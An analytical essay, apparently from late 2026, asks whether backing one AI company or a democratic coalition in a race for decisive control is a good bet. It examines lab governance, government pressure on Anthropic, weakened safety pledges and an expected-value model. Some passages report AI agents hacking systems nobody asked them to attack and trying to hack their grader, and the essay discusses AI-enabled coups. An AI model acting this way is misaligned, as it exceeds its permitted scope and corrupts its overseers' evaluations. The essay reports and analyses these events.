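The American nuclear monopoly was probably not a decisive advantage. The United States had fewer than 15 bombs until mid-1947 and only about 50 a year later, while the Soviet army was strong enough to threaten western Europe. A war would have been long and destructive, so Truman had practical as well as moral reasons for restraint. A supporter of betting on one group could fairly say that the worst actor did not win this race, and that Truman held back even though he had just destroyed two cities. But we can't tell from these four years what a president would do with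 a lead that made conquest easy.

This case shows that scientists can lose control of a project they started, but not how often that happens, and it is famous partly because they lost control so dramatically. The scientists had also invited the government in during a war, and they never owned the factories. Today's AI companies have private money, their own customers and considerable legal protection, which might let their founders keep control for longer. The recent history of these companies is therefore a better guide to how secure their founders are.

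### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

OpenAI's founders designed it to prevent investors from taking control. They set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and when it created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control, with a duty to humanity rather than to investors. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, made a bet much like the one in this argument when it pledged 30 million dollars to OpenAI and its executive director joined the board. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

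On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, then offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had a financial interest in the outcome, since a planned share sale would have let them sell their shares at a company valuation of about 86 billion dollars. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

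The two sides still disagree about what the board was protecting. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and that board members had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm hired by the new board concluded that there had been a breakdown in trust, that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct did not require it. By that weekend, donors who had backed OpenAI because they trusted the board were on the opposite side from those who had backed it because they trusted Altman.

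The board lost because it had no winning coalition. OpenAI's staff and its main investor could make the company worthless by leaving, and the board had nothing to offer them in return for staying. If AI had been doing most of the staff's work, control might have gone to whoever could instruct the AI systems. That could have been the chief executive, or the board if it had legal authority and a way to enforce it.

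OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company, but in a weaker form. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit own shares in the company but no longer control it. The company dropped that part of the plan the following May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. These two officials had more influence on the outcome than the nonprofit's donors, few of whom had probably thought about them. Under the arrangement completed in October 2025, the nonprofit holds about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent, but the nonprofit appoints the company's directors. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so the two bodies may not check each other much.

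### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so anyone who had backed OpenAI because of them would have seen them leave by early 2021. The founders have tried to make their control of Anthropic harder to take away. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public gives people who buy those shares almost no control.

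Power at Anthropic is divided between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders. The trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by a company they jointly own. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without losing any of that voting power. The founders' control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

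This arrangement makes a takeover by investors very unlikely, which is an advantage for a donor who trusts the founders. It also lets three founders hold a majority of the vote if the other four leave. The donor would then rely on whichever three stayed, and the most scrupulous founders might be the first to leave, as Rotblat was at Los Alamos. The trust is a check on them, and its power has no end date, although it can be amended.

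The trust and the founders' share have not yet faced a crisis like OpenAI's. The trustees could appoint directors who dismiss the chief executive, but staff, customers and suppliers would still have to accept the decision. No voting structure protects a company against its own government either.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Until 2026, the company's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human control. In late 2025, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The main public record of the dispute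 is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain and bar it from working with the government. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

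Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that the law had not caught up with AI, since the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He said current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but did not rule them out permanently. He also offered to help the military move to another supplier.

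The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. The dispute was over whether Anthropic or the Pentagon decides how the military uses Anthropic's AI. Parnell said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions, and that Anthropic's restrictions could put troops at risk, in a statement quoted by the news site Common Dreams.

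On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote that he, as commander-in-chief, decides how the military fights. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the government had first relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after the military had installed them, but had since backed away from it. She also found that officials had kept negotiating with the company immediately after calling it a danger. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

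A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The judges in the majority worried that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still continuing as of November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

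Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the government did not carry out its threat to compel the company, so in that sense the builder kept control of what it had built. But by refusing, Anthropic also lost influence over how the military uses AI, since the Pentagon can buy from companies that accept its terms. If other suppliers' models are nearly as good, a scrupulous company's refusal mostly changes which company supplies the military. If Claude had been far better than its rivals, the Pentagon would have had more difficulty replacing it, but the government would also have had more reason to compel Anthropic.

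Even while they lasted, Anthropic's restrictions were weaker than they might sound. The court found that they were only contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used its models. In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought recommends technically enforced terms of service, because a leader who wanted to remove them would need someone else's cooperation.

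The report also describes a company that trains AI to follow any legal instruction, after managers reject engineers' calls for ethical limits as bad for productivity. The system would obey unethical orders that the law had not anticipated, including some that could later make a coup easier. A standard such as "all lawful uses" has this weakness. Letting a private company veto military decisions instead would give it power that voters never gave it.

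### The order to withdraw Fable

The government intervened much more abruptly in June. Anthropic had released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted cyberdefence partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June, three days after the release, to cut off both versions for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

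Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave his reasons in a letter to Amodei. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. He relied on a 2018 law on exports of emerging technologies. One expert said the department had never used the law this way, and others doubted that it applied, because customers use these models remotely and the company doesn't normally export them.

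The order followed a report in which researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic responded:

- In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials say that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more powerful version. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and a source familiar with the calls said that the company had brushed off the government's initial concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in their first call, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.
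- In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reports that the method had exposed only routine defensive work. Several weaker models, including one of OpenAI's, found the same software flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same.

People close to the matter told The Irish Times that agencies within the same department had approved Fable days before its release (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). If so, either the department learned something important within a week or parts of it disagreed. Outsiders had little way to find out which. Four members of the House asked Lutnick for the technical evidence, the legal basis and the name of whoever would decide when access could resume (*Recent Application of Export Administration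 Regulations*, 2026). In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, assign technical staff to work with government testers, and set aside computing power for their research. The administration had indicated from the start that it wanted a quick solution. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and put Fable back on general release (quoted in InfoQ, 2026).

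The government had quarrelled with Anthropic, but it also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). This makes retaliation a less complete explanation for the government's demands, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

Lutnick's power to stop Anthropic from selling a model did not give him control over what the model did. The order also did not cover Anthropic's American employees, so it would not have stopped the company from using Mythos for its own research. That gap could matter a great deal in a contest for control, because a company close to a decisive advantage might care less about sales than about improving its next system. But one official cut off access to a company's best model within hours, even for some of the people who had built it. A company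 that depends on chips, electricity and American staff would find it hard to resist a government that wanted more control.

### Theft

A thief who copied a model's files could also gain control of it. The atomic bomb is again a precedent. Scientists had started the project to stop Hitler, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents the design of the plutonium bomb. This helped Stalin's government build its first bomb, which was very similar.

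Stealing a model leaves the original in place, so theft would usually add a contender rather than replace the winner. The thief would still need enough computing power to run the model on a large scale and the expertise to improve it. An insider could do more damage than a foreign spy. For example, an executive who secretly obtained a copy without safeguards could run it on the company's own computers.

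### The offices that a bet favours

The donor in the earlier example needed the favoured group to have about a one-in-three chance of control. Suppose the group's project has an even chance of winning, and the group has a 60 per cent chance of keeping command if it does. The group then has a 30 per cent chance of control. If anyone else in control would deliver a future worth 5 points, the bet is worth about 17, less than the 18 the donor could expect without it. But if a government took command from the group and delivered a future worth 20, the bet would be worth nearly 20. The donor therefore needs to judge both how likely a takeover is and who would take over.

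In practice, money given to an American AI company helps whoever holds a few key positions when the technology becomes decisive. Inside the company, these are the chief executive and those with the power to dismiss them, such as OpenAI's nonprofit directors or Anthropic's trustees. Outside it, the key position is the presidency, because the president commands the armed forces and appoints the secretaries of defence and commerce. In 2026, those two secretaries used laws written to deal with espionage, sabotage and exports against an AI company, and courts took months to rule on the Pentagon's measures.

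The company's researchers and early donors hold none of these offices. They have some influence as long as the chief executive needs them, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that this influence can be large. It will shrink as AI takes over their work, while the state's interest is likely to grow as AI becomes more useful in war.

The person who starts a project may also leave office before it is finished. Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb, but Truman was president when it was ready. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a donor who expects a decisive advantage after that date would be helping a president who is not yet known. One defence of concentrated control, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, accepts that the outcome depends on who ends up in charge. Its example of where to put a lot of effort is the 2028 presidential election, rather than any AI company.

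## What has competition among AI companies rewarded so far?

AI companies have been competing for more than ten years, but their history is only weak evidence of what a contest for control might reward. Only a few companies have ever been near the front, so luck could explain which ones lead. None has a decisive advantage, and a company may behave differently when it is competing for control rather than customers. Outsiders also can't observe motives, and they can't infer them from published promises, because a company that only wants to look careful will make similar promises to one that wants to be careful.

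### The leaders and their origins

As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest models open to the public, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, citing two consecutive profitable quarters. Later that month, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

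OpenAI and Anthropic both began with a stated concern for safety. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, partly because they feared that Google would otherwise control the technology. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they thought the size of the risk depended on the choices of the people building AI, so a careful company could lower the risk for everyone by publishing its safety methods and setting an example that others would copy.

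Google bought its main AI laboratory, DeepMind, in 2014. DeepMind's founders had started it in London four years earlier. They already worried about the dangers of advanced AI and reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale.

This history counts against a simple version of the argument, that any group that cares about safety quickly falls behind. How strongly it does so depends on how easily it could have happened by chance. Five American developers signed a White House safety accord in September 2026: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Three leaders drawn at random from those five would include both OpenAI and Anthropic 30 per cent of the time. If Google also counts as safety-minded because of DeepMind, the chance that all three would lead falls to 10 per cent. Neither figure is low enough to rule out luck. It is also debatable which companies count as safety-minded, since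 Elon Musk, who founded xAI, helped to found OpenAI and has warned about AI for years.

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that these companies lead because their founders saw the technology's potential sooner, and that their scruples made little difference either way. People who worried about advanced AI in 2010 or 2015 mostly did so because they expected it to work, when few others did, so the same belief could make someone both start early and worry. Amodei, for example, writes that he joined the field in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him that AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research, and that he soon saw serious risks as well.

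### Anthropic's promise to pause

A founder's good intentions give a donor little reassurance if competition weakens them. Outsiders can check for this most easily in companies' written commitments, because these are dated and their versions can be compared.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

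Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. It now separates the precautions it plans to take whatever its rivals do from a stricter list it recommends to the whole industry. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change:

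- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. But the tests did not prove that the models were dangerous, and by the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had shifted towards economic growth and competitiveness.
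- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that it was "currently not possible" to protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

The company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition", Firstpost reported. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened, so it gave up the promise in anticipation.

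Gan's model partly supports this argument. In the model, a laboratory that slowed down alone lost almost all chance of winning, but it still made a catastrophe somewhat less likely. A lone pause would make the world less safe only if the careful laboratory contributed something the model omits, such as safety research that its rivals also use.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some have concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. In its defence, Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy as it learned more. Critics reply that if the promise to pause depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have written that condition into the original policy.

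The current policy does contain such conditions for "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to match them.

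The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* also takes as many precautions as its lead allows. Fudenberg and Koh describe a similar equilibrium, in which a firm that is behind always develops at full speed. The leader goes a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until the research or its rival catches up. A promise to take only the precautions that a lead allows gives the least protection in a close race against a careless rival, which is when the models suggest developers are most tempted to cut corners.

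Anthropic may already be in that position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told prospective investors it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. Because OpenAI was so close, Anthropic was unlikely to have clear evidence that no competitor would soon reach the same point, so its promise to delay probably didn't apply.

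Yet on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This suggests the company is sometimes more cautious than its written policy requires. But a pause in general release, like the government's order to withdraw Fable, does not stop the company from using a new model for its own research.

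Some of Anthropic's smaller revisions have loosened its commitments, and others have tightened them. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it decided that they did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, because it thought the dangers in question did not warrant that protection. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, it narrowed the requirement for sharing the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

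Anthropic has also kept at least one of the non-binding goals that replaced its firmer promises. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons safeguards. The system was meant to find everything that outside participants in the company's reward programme could. Anthropic chose this goal and judged its own success, so meeting it is weaker evidence of restraint than keeping a promise that required a sacrifice would be.

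In the policy, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry restrict and monitor how their own people, including the chief executive, use AI once it can automate research. Anthropic's own plan is to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. This would help to expose a chief executive who was secretly taking command of the AI, but only if somebody else could read the results and act on them.

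### OpenAI's and Google's changes

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, graded models by the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if that risk was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if the risk was high or lower.

OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, adding that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

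Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of a change that made testing for disinformation voluntary. The Decoder noted that the rewrite came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's comparison of the two versions, argues that the new one commits OpenAI to little because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

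In 2018, after employees protested a military contract, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both pledges in February 2025. In the announcement, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should be the ones to lead.

All three companies therefore loosened a promise within about a year, and all three mentioned competition. Under the loosened promises, OpenAI may lower its requirements when a rival is careless, subject to its four conditions, while Anthropic must raise its requirements when it is well ahead or when its rivals are careful.

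### What caution has cost and what it has won

Caution probably set Anthropic and Google back the most in 2022. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model by that summer but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. Google was also reluctant to release its own capable chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and it gained an estimated 100 million users in about two months. This drew Google and Anthropic into a faster race, and both released chatbots the following spring.

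However, Anthropic and Google recovered, and four years later both are level with OpenAI or close to it. They might never have had that chance if OpenAI had gained a decisive advantage in 2022 rather than released a popular product.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, to stay true to its mission. He is not a neutral source, and outsiders can check only some of these sacrifices, such as Anthropic's refusal to lift two restrictions on military use. That refusal led the president to bar federal agencies from using its models. The National (2026) observed that the White House, despite its stated commitment to deregulation, had taken a regulatory approach to Anthropic.

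Competition has also rewarded caution. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks each of them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and finds that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this part of his theory a "race to the top". It depends on companies needing skilled staff, which also limits a ruthless contender, so it would weaken if AI took over the researchers' work.

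Anthropic has gained influence over its rivals' policies too. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks, and GovAI also traces these laws to the companies' voluntary ones. But copying can also lower standards. OpenAI made allowances for careless rivals in its framework ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and a company finds it easier to drop a promise when a competitor has already qualified a similar one.

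Investors have apparently not minded warnings or accidents much. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to one of the highest valuations in the world. On 29 September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu, who describes that report, writes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may have hurt the company, but it still expected to raise a great deal of money in the meantime.

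Other companies had such accidents too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions a similar disclosure by Meta and the four break-ins by Anthropic's models. In the model by Han and colleagues, exposure matters little when a large prize is close. Investors may believe that such a prize is close, or they may have judged that the accidents did little damage.

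### Attempts to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He had dismissed earlier proposals for a pause because he thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind.

The first is that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

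His plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and METR's evaluators soon began work there. The second step needs the government's help because some agreements between competitors could be illegal.

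Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support for the proposal, and over 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking Washington to back international work on the tools needed for a slowdown. Others distrusted the proposal. Karpf agreed that a commercial race would produce bad outcomes, but did not think the company winning it should help set the rules. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argued that slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there from competitors.

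A leading company's call for a slowdown is weak evidence of its motives, because a selfish company would also want to freeze the race while it was ahead. Amodei presents the plan as a way to gain time without sacrificing companies' commercial advantage or America's lead. Letting in outside evaluators is better evidence, since they might publish something embarrassing. Altman's and Musk's support is slightly more informative than Amodei's if their companies were behind, because a slowdown could make it harder for them to catch up. But all three could endorse the general idea without giving up much, knowing that it would bind nobody until the government acted.

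The government chose a milder agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI. The others were Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that each company agreed to:

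1. Monitor its models during training and use, for instance for dangerous biological or hacking abilities, and make sure they don't break into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works and fixing any problems.
3. Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same things.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive all these people's reports and see that the company acts on them.

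The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It also doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI, which was the main thing Amodei had asked for. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. A company that already had outside evaluators and an independent board committee would have had to change very little, but the accord may do more at companies that had neither, if they keep to it.

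Trump had already rejected a slowdown. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on 26 September he compared fears about AI to hoaxes and said people who wanted to slow it down were trying to stop America's progress. He also rejected cooperation with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later, he said working with Chinese President Xi Jinping on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

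The refusal was only partial. Trump and Xi had just met in Washington, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed on a way for their governments to communicate about AI safety. Amodei describes it as a hotline for reporting incidents. But at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again opposed global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

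Neither leader's position reveals much about his values. A state that is behind gains from slowing the race whether or not it cares about safety, and a state that is ahead has less to gain from sharing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, though, a large lead allows a team to take precautions and still win. If America leads by as much as Trump says, it could slow down more easily than China.

### Selection, incentives or neither

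OpenAI and Anthropic both professed concern about safety and are both near the front, which suggests that competition has not strongly selected against companies that do so. The record is too short to rule out a weaker effect, and it can't show whether the leaders' private values are better or worse than those of the companies they beat. Most failed contenders left no safety policies to compare.

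Selection could also act on people within a company, if careful people leave and careless ones stay. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Trent describes how Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon, put the danger above 10 per cent within ten years, and kept his job. These departures do not show that this kind of selection is happening. Some who leave also take their caution to a rival, as Anthropic's founders did.

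The changes to written promises fit an incentive effect better. Three companies with different founders, owners and histories all loosened commitments between February 2025 and February 2026, which suggests that they faced a common pressure. Rivalry was one pressure, but the political climate had also changed, and Anthropic had learned that its early thresholds were hard to measure. A company that wants to drop a promise anyway can also use competition as an excuse. Still, Anthropic's first policy would have required it to lose ground to rivals in circumstances where its current policy would not, and the company says that a central reason for the difference is what other developers might do.

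Anthropic's pause in releasing new models could provide further evidence. If a rival releases something much better and Anthropic resumes before its safeguards are ready, competition will be the obvious explanation. Outsiders would not know whether the company resumed to protect its profits or because it believed a careful developer must stay among the leaders to do any good, but the danger from the unfinished safeguards would be the same either way.

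## Does the argument defeat the case for betting on one group?

Most people who argue publicly for letting one side win mean an alliance of countries rather than a company. Their case is stronger than the donor's in some ways, and their views have changed since they first made it.

### The bet on a democratic coalition

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the democracies without a serious rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument that June in *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give those who had it complete dominance over those who didn't, and wanted the United States to build it first.

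*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes both essays and sets out their reasoning. On this reasoning, the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If that state were authoritarian, the democracies would be at its mercy. It would be naive to rely on an agreement in which everyone holds back, so the democracies have to win. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a publicly funded race for advanced AI, modeled on the Manhattan Project.

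This bet depends less on anyone's character than the donor's does. Aschenbrenner hoped that Americans could "rely on the wisdom of the Framers", whose constitution divides power so that no single leader has too much. Katzke and Futerman reply that an AI that could overpower China's armed forces could also overpower any opposition in Washington, which would make a coup much easier for the few people in command of it. They add that a project built in a hurry and in secret would leave little time for the political oversight that might prevent this. The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling the strategy fundamentally flawed and against America's own security interests.

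Amodei has since put more weight on the danger of going too fast. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it was deeply unclear whether our institutions were mature enough to handle the power that AI would bring. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarises his position as wanting democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By June, he wanted binding regulation that would require the most advanced models to pass tests, as airliners must.

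In July, Amodei and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter asking Washington for tools to slow AI down, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026) notes that shortly before, Amodei had repeated his original warning about authoritarian governments building stronger models than America's. His plan from that September aims to slow the race without giving up America's lead.

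### What the bet has to beat

Suppose that a future under the favoured group would be worth 1, a future under any other winner 0.1, and a pluralistic future, in which many groups with different values keep real power, 0.5. Suppose too that a contest for control adds a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. If the favoured group wins with probability p, the contest is worth

0.9 × (p + 0.1 × (1 − p)) = 0.09 + 0.81p

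This is more than 0.5 only if p is above 51 per cent. The donor in the earlier example needed a chance of only about one in three, mainly because the alternative there was worth a third as much as the favoured group's future, whereas here it is worth half as much.

With five equal contenders, the group has a one-in-five chance of winning and the contest is worth 0.25, about half as much as the pluralistic future. With one equally matched rival, the contest is worth 0.495 and the donor should be almost indifferent between the two. But if that rival is ruthless and three times as likely to win as the group, the contest is worth only 0.29. The selection effect can therefore decide whether the bet is worthwhile when the group would otherwise be close to the threshold, but in a crowded field the bet fails even without that effect.

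The inputs are guesses, so it helps to change them one at a time.

| Change to the original figures | Chance of winning that the bet needs |
|---|---|
| None | 51 per cent |
| The contest adds no risk of losing everything | 44 per cent |
| The contest adds a 30 per cent risk | 68 per cent |
| Another winner's future is worth 0.3 | 37 per cent |
| Another winner's future is worth −1 | 78 per cent |
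| The pluralistic future is worth 0.3 | 26 per cent |
| The pluralistic future is worth 0.7 | 75 per cent |
| The favoured group's future is worth 0.8 | 65 per cent |
| The favoured group's future is worth 0.6 | 91 per cent |

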